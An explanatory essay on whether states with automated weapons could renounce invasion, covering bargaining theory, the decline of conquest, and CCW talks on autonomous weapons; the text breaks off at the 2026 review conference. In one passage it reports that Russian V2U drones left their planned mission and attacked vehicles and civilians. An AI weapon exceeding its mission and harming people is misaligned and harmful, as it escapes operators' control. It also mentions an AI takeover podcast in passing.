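# Peaceful coexistence among states with automated weapons, and which conflict might remain acceptable

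## What peaceful coexistence would mean, and why states go to war

Peaceful coexistence is the idea that states with opposed interests or political systems can give up war and still compete by other means. Diplomats made the phrase famous in the 1950s, with nuclear war in mind. Armies have since begun to hand their fighting to automated weapons: drones, ground robots and AI systems that do work soldiers used to do, whether or not a person still approves each attack. This raises the narrower, more practical question of whether states could agree to end invasion, and make the agreement hold, while still competing through trade, espionage and perhaps limited cyber operations.

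Invasion means the entry of a state's armed forces, crewed or uncrewed, into another state's territory without its consent, to seize or control that territory. Sending a column of robots to take a town in another state is an invasion, but imposing a tariff or stealing a blueprint is not. Because states would remain rivals under the bargain, its prospects depend on what they have already promised one another and on why they fight despite the great harm to both sides.

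### Three versions of the idea

The best-known statement of peaceful coexistence is in the preamble of a trade treaty, the *Agreement Between the People's Republic of China and the Republic of India* (1954), which regulates commerce and pilgrimage between India and Tibet. The preamble lists Five Principles: mutual respect for territorial integrity and sovereignty, mutual non-aggression, mutual non-interference in internal affairs, equality and mutual benefit, and peaceful coexistence. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *China's Initiation of the Five Principles of Peaceful Co-Existence*, the Chinese premier Zhou Enlai proposed them on 31 December 1953. Indians tend to see them as the joint work of Zhou and Jawaharlal Nehru, India's prime minister, though China Media Project's *Five Principles of Peaceful Coexistence* cites an Indian interpreter at the talks who gave Zhou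 all the credit.

The articles after the preamble cover trade agencies, mountain passes, mule drivers and pilgrims' permits. None of them deals with a breach of the principles. Article 6 limited the agreement to eight years unless both sides agreed to extend it. It expired in 1962, and that autumn China and India fought a war over their Himalayan border. But the principles survived as doctrine, and Xi Jinping calls them the "cornerstone" of Chinese foreign policy.

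The Five Principles do not say how rival states should compete. In *On peaceful coexistence*, written for American readers of *Foreign Affairs*, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev (1959) repeated the promises of non-aggression and non-interference and proposed that the socialist and capitalist systems "compete without war" over which gave people better lives. Trade would be unrestricted, and the argument over ideas would continue at full strength. Khrushchev expected his side to win, and predicted that the socialist countries would produce a little more than half of world output once their current plans were complete.

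Khrushchev thought the losing side would not resort to war, partly because the hydrogen bomb had left no country out of reach and partly because the growing power of the socialist states would make any militarist hesitate. He also claimed that a socialist society contains no class that profits from war. He discussed disarmament and trade at length but did not say who would punish a state that broke the rules.

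The CIA's *Comments on Khrushchev's Article in Foreign Affairs* (1959) called his approach an almost classic "double track", because he had ignored the subversive work of the international communist movement. The diplomat George Kennan (1960), in *Peaceful Coexistence*, accused the Soviet leaders of insincerity. Both had some reason for doubt, since Soviet troops had crushed an uprising in Hungary in 1956. But even if Khrushchev was sincere, two governments can both renounce force and still disagree about which borders and regimes this protects. In his *Foreign Affairs* article, he demanded a new status for West Berlin and rejected the suggestion that coexistence should bind Moscow to the status quo.

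The third version includes AI from the start. In the 2023 podcast episode *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, Dwarkesh Patel asked Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had led the language-model alignment team at OpenAI, to describe a good world after the arrival of human-level AI. Christiano's typical future still had economic and military competition between groups of people. As AI systems improve, people find it less worthwhile to spend their own time making money or fighting, so AI systems run the companies and fight the wars on their behalf. Christiano did not think this was the best world imaginable. He preferred it among the achievable ones because it separates the arrival of AI, which happens within years, from people's decisions about what to hand over to it, which may take generations. In the very long run, he expected something like a strong world government and almost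 no war.

In Christiano's long middle period, states still go to war, but the fighting is automated. The question of coexistence is whether states could stop invading one another during that period without first building a world government.

### What the law forbids, and what it lets a victim do

Treaty law already contains much of what a ban on invasion would need. Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter bars members from the "threat or use of force" against another state's territory or political independence, and Article 2(3) obliges them to settle disputes peacefully. Chapter VII contains the exceptions. The Security Council may order economic measures or take military action against a threat to the peace, and Article 51 preserves the right of individual or collective self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", until the Council has acted.

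Governments then spent more than twenty years trying to say what aggression is. One legal expert who worked on the problem for the UN concluded that it was by its very essence "not susceptible of definition", as Wilmshurst, in *Definition of Aggression*, recounts, and three special committees failed before a fourth succeeded. The UN General Assembly's *Definition of Aggression*, adopted in 1974, lists seven acts:

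- invasion, attack, military occupation "however temporary", or annexation by force;
- bombardment, or the use of any weapons against another state's territory;
- a blockade of ports or coasts;
- an attack on another state's land, sea or air forces, or its marine and air fleets;
- the use of troops stationed abroad in breach of the host's conditions, or after its permission ends;
- lending territory to another state for aggression against a third;
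- sending armed bands or mercenaries whose acts are as grave as those above.

The Definition's list of acts of aggression is not exhaustive, and the Security Council may decide that a particular act was too minor to count. The list does not include espionage, sanctions, tariffs or propaganda. Territory gained by aggression cannot lawfully become the aggressor's. The wording applies whether or not a human is in the vehicle, so a state could not escape it by sending robots. The Definition was meant to guide the Security Council, but Wilmshurst found in 2008 that the Council had rarely if ever used it.

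Under the Charter, a "use of force" is illegal, but it gives the victim, and any state the victim asks for help, the right to respond with force only if it amounts to an "armed attack". The leading case is the International Court of Justice's *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986). The United States had mined Nicaraguan harbours, supported attacks on oil installations and a naval base, and armed the contras, rebels who were fighting the Nicaraguan government. It pleaded collective self-defence, arguing that Nicaragua was arming rebels in El Salvador.

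The Court rejected the plea by twelve votes to three. It held that arming and training rebels can breach the ban on force but is not an armed attack. A state commits an armed attack when it sends regular forces across a border, or when it sends armed bands whose operation would count as an armed attack, given its scale and effects, if regular troops had carried it out. Other states have no right of collective armed response to anything less. The Court also found that funding the contras was unlawful intervention but not a use of force. It found that American economic measures were not unlawful intervention, although the trade embargo broke a 1956 friendship treaty between the two countries.

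Most governments that have taken a position accept that some illegal uses of force do not justify force in self-defence. Schmitt and Pakkam (2024), in *Cyberspace and the Jus ad Bellum*, compared national statements on cyber operations and found the United States an outlier in its view that any illegal use of force may justify force in self-defence. On the prevailing view, the victim of a lesser use of force is limited to retorsion (unfriendly but lawful acts, such as expelling diplomats), countermeasures (normally unlawful acts taken to make the wrongdoer stop), or a plea of necessity.

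Judge Jennings, one of the three dissenters in the Nicaragua case, thought a high threshold for armed attack was dangerous. In a passage Zweifach revives in *Plugging the Gap*, he objected to leaving "a large area" in which states may not answer force with force and the UN force that should have protected them does not exist. His concern was reasonable, but a low threshold is also dangerous, because it turns every border shooting into a lawful occasion for war. Any settlement that ends invasion but tolerates conflict short of armed attack has to set a threshold that balances these risks. Some acts short of armed attack are lawful and others are not, and the settlement has to account for this.

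### Why states fight when both would rather settle

Invasion has been illegal since 1945 and states still invade, so law alone cannot prevent war. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, asks why leaders fail to find a peaceful settlement. War is costly and risky, so there should be some division of whatever is in dispute that leaves both sides better off than fighting.

Suppose two states, A and B, dispute a province worth 100. If they fight, A wins the whole province with probability 0.6, and each side loses 10 whatever the outcome. Fighting is then worth 60 − 10 = 50 to A and 40 − 10 = 30 to B, so both prefer any split that gives A between 50 and 70. The width of that range, 20, equals their combined losses from war. In general, if the prize is worth V, A's chance of winning is p, and the losses to A and B are a and b, A's peaceful share can lie anywhere from pV − a to pV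 + b. The range narrows as war becomes less destructive. If each side lost only 2, the acceptable splits would give A between 58 and 62, but some range remains as long as war involves any loss.

*Rationalist explanations for war* reduces the possible reasons bargaining fails to essentially two. One is private information. Suppose A's chance of winning is either 0.6 or 0.3, and only A knows which. A strong A will not take less than 50, while a weak A would settle for 20. A will say it is strong in either case, because the claim is easy to make and a weak A gains 30 if B believes it. B can offer 50 and be sure of peace. Or it can offer 20, in which case it keeps 80 if A is weak and gets a war worth 30 if A is strong. If B thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that A is strong, the low offer is worth 65 on average, against 50 for the safe one. A sensible B therefore makes the low offer and runs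 a 30 per cent risk of a war that neither side wants. A cannot always remove this risk by showing B the evidence, since revealing a secret weapon may destroy its advantage.

The other reason is a commitment problem, in which a bargain that both sides prefer to war fails because one of them could profit by breaking it later. In the first example, with nothing hidden, suppose that A's chance of winning will rise from 0.6 to 0.9 before the two settle the division. War will then be worth 80 to A, so A will accept nothing less, and B can expect at most 20. B can expect 30 by fighting now, so it may do so. Both would do better with a permanent split of 65 to 35 than by fighting now. A can promise that split, and may even mean it, but B knows that A will have reason to demand more once it is stronger.

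B is sure to prefer war now if the rise in A's chance of winning, multiplied by the value of the prize, exceeds the total cost of the war. Here that means a rise from 0.6 to above 0.8. If war cost each side only 2, a rise to above 0.64 would be enough. If enforcement made A certain to lose more than 35 by reopening the 65–35 split, A would gain nothing by doing so, even if it could then take the whole province. B could then believe the promise and would have no reason to strike first.

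People often propose a third cause, that some things, such as a holy city or a strait, cannot be divided. Powell (2006) argues that this is also a commitment problem. The two states could draw lots for the city, with a 0.6 chance for A. The draw would be worth 60 to A and 40 to B, better for each than war, but whoever loses may refuse to hand the city over. Powell also thinks that explanations from private information have limits, and that commitment problems may help to overcome them. Long wars suggest these limits, because a few years of fighting ought to teach both sides how strong they are.

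The same numbers can illustrate the security dilemma. Suppose A buys drones only to guard its border, but they would also raise its chance of winning an attack from 0.6 to 0.7. War is now worth 20 to B instead of 30, so B could be pushed into a worse bargain whatever A intends. If B buys enough drones to bring the odds back to 0.6, the range of splits returns to what it was, and both states have paid for drones. If B cannot keep up and expects A to keep buying, it is in the same position as the state facing a rising power in the earlier example. The dilemma eases when a weapon helps only the defender and the neighbours can see that it does, but whether drones are such a weapon is disputed.

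The LessWrong essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's theory to a race for artificial superintelligence. It argues that both mechanisms, especially the commitment problem, create a significant risk that a state will attack first if it sees a rival about to pull ahead. A state about to field a decisive automated army would put its neighbours in much the same position.

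The theory assumes that A and B each act like one person who judges the losses from war correctly. Real rulers may keep the spoils while others bear the losses, or may be wrong about the odds, and then they can fight even when a good split is available. Still, the theory shows a weakness in Khrushchev's argument that peace was safe with states that had no interest in war. War can happen in these examples even though neither state has an interest in it.

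### What automated weapons do now

Most of the evidence comes from Ukraine. Vision of Humanity, the Institute for Economics and Peace's site, counts more than 42,000 drone strike events worldwide in 2025, up from 364 in 2018, and attributes about four in five of the strikes since 2018 to the war between Russia and Ukraine. *From AI to Starlink* (2026), an AFP report published by BSS, quotes the Ukrainian defence minister as saying that drones do up to 80 per cent of battlefield damage. Drones monitor a "kill zone" up to 20 kilometres deep, where tanks are easy targets and soldiers move only in small groups.

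People still steer many of these machines. In *Russia and Ukraine wage high-tech war in the 'death zone'*, Indyukhova (2026) followed a Ukrainian unit that sends supplies to the front by ground robot each night. A pilot 40 kilometres away drove one of the robots until a Russian drone set its cargo on fire. The unit also had a robot armed with a heavy machine gun and ready for deployment.

Other systems automate part of the job. Ukrainian firms make guidance software that steers a drone just before impact, when the radio link usually fails. The Saker Scout drone can recognise 64 categories of Russian equipment and strike on its own after it loses its signal, according to Vision of Humanity. Elsewhere, the machine proposes a target and a person approves it. In Gaza, a system named Lavender had at one point flagged as many as 37,000 people. Israeli officers working from its lists often spent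 only 20 seconds on a name before they authorised a strike, so their approval may have been only a formality. In the 2026 war against Iran, American forces used the Maven system to recommend targets and made 900 strikes in the first 12 hours. People approved most targeting decisions but originated few.

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Vision of Humanity judges that Russia has probably fielded one, the V2U, a drone that looks for targets with no link to an operator. In May 2025, seven V2Us reportedly left their planned mission, formed a holding pattern and together attacked vehicles and civilians. But the military expert Kateryna Bondar told AFP that AI was helping people, not replacing them. Both accounts can be true if weapons like the V2U are still a small part of a mostly piloted force.

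Taking and holding ground is the military task that matters most for invasion. An infantryman in eastern Ukraine told AFP that a position is not yours until you plant the flag with your own hands. Ukrainian forces have since captured an enemy position using only unmanned systems, the first such capture according to Vision of Humanity.

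## Outlawing conquest and shutting out those who attempt it

One remedy for the commitment problem is to remove what a state gains by breaking a bargain. If no other government recognizes a state's capture of a province, and few will buy what the province produces, it may not be worth fighting for. *The Internationalists* (2017), by the Yale law professors Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro, makes the fullest case that law can do this without an army above the states. It traces the shift away from recognizing conquest to the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928, a treaty outlawing war that failed so visibly in the 1930s that people came to cite it as an example of naivety.

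### How a ban could make conquest pay less

Hathaway and Shapiro argue that before 1928, war was a lawful way to press a claim. A state that said another had wronged it could seize territory as compensation, and if it won, it legally owned the territory, however weak its claim. In the 1840s President James Polk justified the American conquest of Mexican territory partly as the collection of unpaid debts. In *Law, War, and Four Modes of Conflict*, a critical review of their book, Brazeal explains that the old rules also protected the conqueror from other states. A neutral state had to be strictly impartial, so it broke the law if it put an embargo on the aggressor alone.

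The Pact's parties renounced war as an instrument of national policy and promised to settle their disputes only by "pacific means". It set up no court and no penalty. Hathaway and Shapiro think it mattered anyway, because so many other rules had depended on war being legal. If war was illegal, a state could no longer gain legal title to land by conquering it, a treaty signed under threat of invasion could no longer bind the victim, and neutral states could take the victim's side.

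The first serious test of the Pact came in September 1931, when Japan invaded Manchuria, in north-eastern China. Henry Stimson, the American secretary of state, wanted to threaten Japan into backing down but found no support. In January 1932 he instead told Japan and China that the United States would not "recognize any situation, treaty or agreement" brought about by breaching the Pact. This became known as the Stimson doctrine, and the League of Nations endorsed it within weeks.

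The motives for non-recognition were mixed. Goettlich points out in *Could conquest return?* that Stimson was also defending the Open Door policy, the American demand for equal trading rights in China, and that a very similar American note of 1915 had been largely ignored. The British foreign secretary, John Simon, arranged for the League to endorse non-recognition partly to avoid stronger measures such as economic sanctions. The doctrine made little difference in Manchuria and did not stop Italy from conquering Ethiopia a few years later.

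Non-recognition works slowly, by obstructing ordinary business. A conqueror without legal title cannot easily sell the territory's resources or even get mail delivered there, as Hathaway and Shapiro observe in their reply to critics in *Roundtable XXI-15* (2019), by Jackson, Gorman and colleagues. Turkey invaded Cyprus in 1974, and only Turkey recognises the Turkish Cypriot republic that followed in the north. *The Ripple Effects of the Illegitimacy of War* (O'Mahoney, 2024) notes that the republic cannot trade directly with the European Union. Such restrictions have made the territory less useful to hold, but Turkish troops are still there after half a century.

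Hathaway and Shapiro argue more broadly that international law works by outcasting, which means enforcing a rule by shutting the violator out of the benefits of cooperation, without using force. The Pact made outcasting possible by changing the law of neutrality. In 1940 the jurist Hersch Lauterpacht argued in a memorandum for the American attorney general, Robert Jackson, that the Pact had ended neutral states' duty of impartiality. Jackson used the argument the next year to defend supplying arms to Britain while the United States was still officially at peace.

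Their historical model is medieval Iceland, which had laws and courts but no executive to carry out the judgments. Brazeal thinks the courts matter a great deal, because rivals who share a law but no judge tend to retaliate against whatever each regards as a breach, which leads to something like a feud. If they also share a judge, the whole community can act against the party the judge names. States have plenty of law about aggression, but the closest thing they have to a judge is the Security Council, where each of the five permanent members has a veto. A coexistence treaty that relied on outcasting would need some other way to decide who had broken it.

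The earlier example of the disputed province shows how much outcasting could achieve if it worked. Suppose embargoes and non-recognition cut the value of a conquered province from 100 to 60, while land A gets by agreement keeps its full value. War is then worth only 0.6 × 60 − 10 = 26 to A, down from 50. B would still concede up to 70, so the range of splits that both prefer to war grows from 50–70 to 26–70.

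Outcasting also helps with the commitment problem. When A's chance of winning rises to 0.9, war is worth 0.9 × 60 − 10 = 44 to A, compared with 80 without the penalty. That is less than the 65 A gets from the permanent split, so B can trust A to keep to the split. Any penalty that reduced the province's value by more than about 17 would be enough. But the calculation assumes that A wants the province for what it produces. A ruler who wants it for glory, or as a buffer against another army, has less to lose from an embargo.

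### The decline of conquest, and the argument about its cause

To test their argument, Hathaway, Shapiro and eighteen law students compiled 254 cases of territorial change involving military conflict between 1816 and 2014. The results appear in the pair's reply to critics, in their article *Outlawing war, it actually worked*, published by Gulf News, and in reviews of their book.

| Period | Conquests per year | Territory taken per year | Average state's yearly risk |
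|---|---|---|---|
| 1816–1928 | 1.21 | 295,486 km² | 1.33% |
| 1929–1948 | 1.15 | slightly less | 1.8% |
| After 1948 | 0.26 | 14,950 km² | 0.17% |

At a yearly risk of 1.33 per cent, the average state could expect to lose territory to a conqueror about once in 75 years, compared with once in nearly 600 years at 0.17 per cent. Before 1928, conquerors took an area equal to eleven Crimeas each year. That yearly figure later fell by about 95 per cent.

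The middle row fits the theory poorly, because in the two decades after the Pact, conquest continued at almost the old rate and the average state's risk rose. In *The False Dawn of International Law*, a review of the book in War on the Rocks, the political scientist Seva Gunitsky concludes that the book's own figures point to causes that arrived in the 1940s: nuclear weapons, new international institutions, growing trade and American dominance. He complains that the book acknowledges these other explanations but never tests the Pact against them.

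Hathaway and Shapiro reply that the conquests of 1929–1948 did not last. After the Second World War, the Allies returned Manchuria to China, freed Ethiopia and undid Germany's conquests in Europe. They restored the borders of 1928, when states signed the Pact, rather than those of 1939, when the war began. Britain, France and the United States took almost no territory for themselves. The return to the 1928 borders suggests that the Pact had some effect.

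Brazeal's simpler explanation is that nearly all the conquerors of those years were Axis powers and the Axis lost. He looks for cases where the two explanations predict different outcomes. The Soviet Union kept Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which it had seized in 1940, and took land from Germany, Poland, Japan, Romania and Finland. The Allies stripped Japan of Korea and Italy of Libya, although both conquests predated the Pact. The winners of a war would be expected to act this way, but a rule dating from 1928 would have produced the opposite result in each case. Brazeal also finds no evidence in the book that the officials who drew the post-war borders had the Pact in mind.

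Brazeal makes the stronger argument about the importance of 1928. Other critics put the turning point earlier. John Mueller, in the *Roundtable*, thinks the First World War had already made war between developed states unacceptable, and that the Pact wrote down an existing norm. A 1907 Hague convention had already restricted the use of force to collect debts, the excuse Polk had used.

Hathaway and Shapiro concede in reply that the Pact needed another world war and the United Nations to make it effective, and that without the Pact some other legal ban would probably have followed. But they point out that one cause does not rule out another, just as two separate fires can both explain why a house burned down. They also argue that the rival explanations implicitly depend on the ban. States use nuclear weapons to deter attack rather than to take land, and they find trade more profitable than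 annexation because they can no longer keep the land they conquer.

This last argument is ingenious but hard to test, because there has been only one post-war era and all the proposed causes were present in it. The cause matters for any new treaty. If the legal ban made conquest unprofitable, states could strengthen it by agreement, but if American power was the main cause, a ban will be only as strong as Washington's interest in it. Gunitsky notes that the book's conclusion makes the system's success depend on American willingness to keep playing a central role, which comes close to accepting the second explanation.

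Some evidence predates the Pact, nuclear weapons and American dominance. Goettlich (2025), in *Territorial Integrity As an Etiquette of Thieves*, finds that between 1815 and 1914 European states never conquered territory from one another's established colonies, although they kept conquering territory inside Europe and seized vast areas from everyone else. In 1885 Russian troops defeated an Afghan force at Panjdeh, in territory that Britain had promised to defend, and Britain came close to war. But a boundary commission that had begun work the year before continued, and Russia kept Panjdeh by giving up other land that had not been in dispute.

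Goettlich attributes this restraint to shared rules about boundaries and to the empires' belief that they were jointly "civilising" the world. In Europe, nationalism gave governments a reason to redraw borders, but they did not think nationalism applied to colonies. He also disputes the claim that might simply made right in the nineteenth century. The right of conquest was a right to govern land already taken, not a right to take it, and South American jurists almost unanimously rejected the right of conquest.

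Power mattered too. When British and French expeditions met at Fashoda, on the Nile, in 1898, France withdrew because it was too weak to fight. Goettlich accepts that peace between the colonial rivals at home was a necessary condition. Even so, his evidence shows that bitter competitors can leave one another's possessions alone for a century without a universal treaty or an enforcer. But the empires respected one another's borders while conquering peoples they did not regard as part of their group, and great powers could likewise keep a modern pact against invading each other while conquering outsiders.

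### Small seizures and the wording of a ban

The decline looks different when the count includes failed attempts and seizures of very small places. Dan Altman, a political scientist at Georgia State University, has recorded 175 attempts at conquest between 1918 and 2024. According to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), a notice of his book *Taking Territory*, large conquests have become less common but small ones have persisted. Before 1945, states often started a war and then tried to occupy a large area, but since then they have more often seized a small area and then tried to avoid a war.

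A fait accompli is a quick seizure of something small in the hope that the victim will not go to war to recover it. Suppose A lands troops on an island worth 5 to B, and B's losses in a war would come to 10. Even if B were certain to win, fighting would leave it 5 worse off than giving up the island. Outside governments may also hold back, because a serious embargo could cost them more than the island matters to them. But A runs the risk that B may value its reputation more than the island. Argentina took that risk when it seized the Falklands in 1982, and British forces drove it out. Altman finds that miscalculations of this kind have started many of the wars since 1945.

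States have become more careful about which territory they try to seize. In figures from Altman that O'Mahoney reports, 28 per cent of conquest attempts before 1980 targeted uninhabited territory, compared with 60 per cent afterwards, and the share targeting territory without a garrison rose from 31 to 60 per cent. Some of the apparent decline in conquest depends on how scholars count it. An earlier study found that only 27 per cent of territorial conflicts in 1951–2000 redistributed territory, compared with 67 to 90 per cent in previous half-centuries. When Altman applied the same criteria to every period, the figure for 1951–2000 rose to 59 per cent.

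Altman (2020), in *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945*, concludes that states are avoiding aggression likely to lead to war, but have no general objection to changing borders by force. In his view, conquest changed because war declined, not the other way round. This is a serious challenge to Hathaway and Shapiro. If non-recognition were what restrained states, it should discourage seizing an empty island as well as seizing a province, since neither gives the conqueror valid legal title. However, non-recognition may reduce the value of a province, which has goods to export and people who need passports, more than that of an empty island, and Altman's data do not rule this out.

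The first difficulty for a treaty against "invasion" would be small seizures that people may not think of as invasions. Under the definition used here, a few uncrewed boats taking control of a neighbour's uninhabited islet would count. The harder problem is the phrase "another state's territory", because a government that lands on a disputed reef will say that the reef was always its own, as China does in the South China Sea. The treaty could avoid this by fixing the line of actual control as it stood on a particular date and forbidding anyone to move it by force, whoever has the better claim. States that had already lost land would object, with reason, that this protects earlier seizures.

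The penalties also need to fit small seizures. If the only penalty is a total embargo, governments will not impose it over a reef, and everyone knows this in advance. A modest penalty that began automatically and lasted until the intruder left would be more credible. If Altman is right that fear of war is the real restraint, a treaty that barred the victim from answering a small seizure with force would remove that restraint and leave only the penalty.

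Giving governments an easy way out of a territorial dispute would also help. Altman and Lee (2022), in *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate*, find that the economic or ethnic value of land rarely explains why states seize it. States often seize land to be seen seizing it, and the impulse may come from officers looking for promotion. Local officers probably also launched the attack at Panjdeh without authorisation. A standing boundary commission, like the one already meeting there, gives a government somewhere to settle the matter before it has to defend what its officers have done.

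### Is the norm wearing out?

O'Mahoney thinks that states no longer accept war itself as a way of settling disputes, which is a broader change than a ban on taking territory. States declared about 65 per cent of their wars in the nineteenth century, but after 1945 they declared 9 per cent on one count and none on another. More than 70 per cent of interstate wars before 1950 ended with a peace treaty, compared with only 15 per cent since then.

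O'Mahoney explains all this as an effort to manage legitimacy. Governments call an invasion a "special military operation" and prefer a quick grab to an open campaign. Other governments refuse to recognise the result in order to keep their own positions consistent. O'Mahoney counts 21 cases between 1932 and 2014 in which states considered non-recognition, and non-recognition persisted in ten of them.

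The theory explains many facts, including some that look like failures of the norm. This is also its weakness, since it explains both the absence of an invasion and an invasion under a false name by the same belief. A victim may not care much what the invasion is called, but the false name makes it harder for the aggressor to demand title to the territory it has taken, because it has denied conquering any.

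In *Conquests Are Back*, the political scientist Tanisha Fazal (2025) treats rulers' excuses as evidence that the norm against conquest still has some force. She notes that Vladimir Putin denies that Ukraine is a real state, that Beijing says Taiwan has always been Chinese, and that Rwanda's president denies any part in the fighting in eastern Congo. She expects the norm to disappear when rulers no longer feel the need to say such things.

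Fazal thinks that small seizures do more damage than large ones, because they provoke less resistance and so make conquest seem normal. Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014 brought condemnation and some sanctions but little else, and she suggests that this may have prepared the way for the full invasion of 2022. Her other recent example, Azerbaijan's capture of Nagorno-Karabakh in 2023, is less clear, because other states regarded the enclave as part of Azerbaijan even though it had governed itself for three decades. Its capture counts as a conquest only if the ban applies to lines of control as well as to legal borders.

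The erosion may also have limits. Schultz (2025), in *Holding the World Together?*, estimates that 80 per cent of neighbouring pairs of states have either never had a territorial dispute or settled their last one at least twenty years ago. Only 24 pairs, about 7 per cent, have an ongoing dispute that has involved military action in the past two decades. New disputes become very rare after twenty years without one, because people on both sides organise trade, policing and taxes around the border. If Schultz is right, most borders would survive a weaker norm, and a new treaty would be tested at about two dozen of them.

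### Ukraine, Venezuela and Greenland

Russia's war in Ukraine is a clear case of conquest. Russia tried to take over the whole state and, when that failed, annexed parts of it. It justified the annexations by citing referendums rather than a right of conquest, and the UN General Assembly rejected the annexations. Russia has been only partly shut out, because the European Union, the United States and their allies imposed heavy sanctions while many other countries kept normal relations with it.

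Non-recognition depends more on the terms of peace than on where the front line is. In August 2025 Hathaway and Patrick, in *Is the Prohibition on the Use of Force Collapsing?*, feared a settlement that would leave Russia in control of much of the land it had seized. Fazal argues that this would harm the norm less if Russia held the land as it holds Abkhazia and South Ossetia, which most governments still consider part of Georgia. The harm would be greater if other states recognised the transfer, especially if they included the United States. In the earlier example, recognition would raise the value of the conquered province from 60 back towards 100.

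But refusing to recognize conquest may also make wars harder to end. Grotius, the seventeenth-century Dutch jurist, defended even unjust peace treaties because he thought wars might otherwise never end. A victor who cannot gain legal title to territory has less reason to sign a peace treaty, which may be one reason such treaties have become so scarce. A coexistence treaty would have to specify whether a ceasefire can ever transfer title, and it would be better to settle this before a war than during one.

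The American operation in Venezuela was a different kind of violation because the United States annexed nothing. In January 2026 American forces attacked in and around Caracas, captured President Nicolás Maduro and flew him to New York for trial. President Donald Trump said that the United States would "run" the country for a time. Fazal had already distinguished regime change from conquest in *The Return of Conquest?* (2022), where she wrote that the United States set out to topple regimes in Afghanistan and Iraq but left their borders as they were. Hathaway and Shapiro's dataset also leaves out cases of this kind, such as the Soviet intervention in Hungary in 1956.

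A treaty that banned only conquest would therefore have permitted the capture of Maduro. A ban on invasion might not have covered it either, because a raid that removes a president and leaves within hours does not obviously seize or control territory, though Trump's talk of running the country brings it closer to doing so. The UN Charter's wider ban on force already covers such a raid, subject to its usual exceptions. The historian Stephen Wertheim, in the *Roundtable*, makes a similar complaint about defenders of the Pact. It outlawed war as such and never mentioned conquest, but he says they changed the standard by counting only the wars that took land. Closing off annexation may also have made regime change more attractive, an argument Goettlich takes up from Fazal. States that want to live without fear of invasion would presumably want protection from both annexation and regime change.

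The United States has made threats over Greenland, a self-governing part of the Kingdom of Denmark. Hathaway and Patrick record that by August 2025 Trump had refused to rule out taking the island by force. In January 2026 he said that he would not use force, though he still wanted the island. Buying territory from a willing owner is lawful, but the Charter bans threats as well as the use of force. If Denmark sold Greenland because it feared an invasion, the sale would be conquest, which a ban only on sending troops across a border would not cover.

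Greenland also shows that outcasting is hard to use against a state that others depend on. Vanderbilt Law School's *The Prohibition of Annexations is Foundational to the World Order* credits American security commitments with upholding the ban on annexation, and lists American threats among the current dangers to it. Other governments could refuse to recognise an American Greenland, and many probably would. Shutting the United States out of their trade, banking and defence would be much harder, because many of them would lose the benefits of cooperation themselves.

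## Limiting the weapons and forces that an invasion needs

Outcasting takes effect only after a state has seized something. Limits on armaments work earlier, by leaving a state without the forces it would need to invade. In the example of the disputed province, a ceiling on A's forces that kept A's chance of winning below 0.8 would remove B's reason to attack first, as long as B could see that A was keeping to the ceiling.

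Most diplomacy about automated weapons aims mainly to protect civilians, not to limit the forces an invasion needs. For more than a decade, governments have met in Geneva to discuss how armies may use autonomous weapons. An army could obey every rule under discussion there and still use these weapons to conquer a neighbour.

### Rules for using autonomous weapons

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty to which governments have added protocols on particular weapons, such as landmines and blinding lasers. Many of the governments that want a new protocol favour a two-tier approach, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The UN Secretary-General has called for a binding treaty on these lines, as the General Assembly noted in resolution 80/57.

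The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the convention's group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems, shows how the tiers would work. It covers any weapon that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks, even if a person has described the target to it beforehand. The first tier prohibits using such weapons if they are inherently indiscriminate, or if nobody can anticipate and limit their effects as the law requires. Under the second tier, states should limit what types of target a weapon can attack by itself, where, for how long and how many times. They should also be able to switch it off in time and prevent it from significantly changing its own mission without a person.

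The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants both tiers to be stricter. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) asks for a complete ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon would not be likely to kill civilians, or soldiers who were wounded or surrendering. It also expects police forces and armed groups to acquire these weapons once they exist. Under its proposal, other autonomous weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. These objects remain military, whereas a bus that carried soldiers in the morning may be full of civilians by the time a weapon strikes it.

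Russia made the opposing case in September 2026, at a preparatory meeting transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Its delegate argued that the existing laws of war already apply in full, that autonomous weapons can reduce harm to civilians, and that each state should choose its own methods of human control. India warned against stigmatising a new technology and said that states live in "different security realities". The United States prefers voluntary norms, according to the legal news service Jurist.

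Russia's first argument is somewhat persuasive against the draft, because a weapon that no army can use lawfully is already illegal, but much less so against the Red Cross proposals, which would forbid things that the law now permits. The claim that autonomous weapons can spare civilians is plausible for a machine that attacks tanks in open country, but the Red Cross would allow that machine.

Neither tier would do much to prevent an invasion. The definition of autonomous weapons excludes remotely piloted robots, and the Red Cross would still allow autonomous attacks on most of what a neighbour would use to defend itself. The proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people might help indirectly. An occupying army has to control people as well as destroy tanks, and it would still need human operators for every robot that might shoot at people.

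### The review conference of November 2026

By September 2026, more than 70 states were ready to negotiate from the expert group's draft, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). But the group could adopt its report only by consensus, which in the CCW lets any one party block a decision.

The group adopted a report on 4 September, after American and Russian diplomats had cut parts of it on the last day. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which summarizes an investigation by *The Washington Post*, reported that they had forced out a requirement for people to review the targets that AI selects. 谭's *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026), a summary of the same investigation for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, adds that they removed requirements for weapons to work predictably and reliably and for users to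 consider ethics. The two countries each brought roughly ten lawyers to a closed session, and smaller delegations could not keep up with the edits. The *Post* relied partly on three unnamed people, but Austria complained on the record a week later that "a few delegations" had brought fundamental changes at the last minute.

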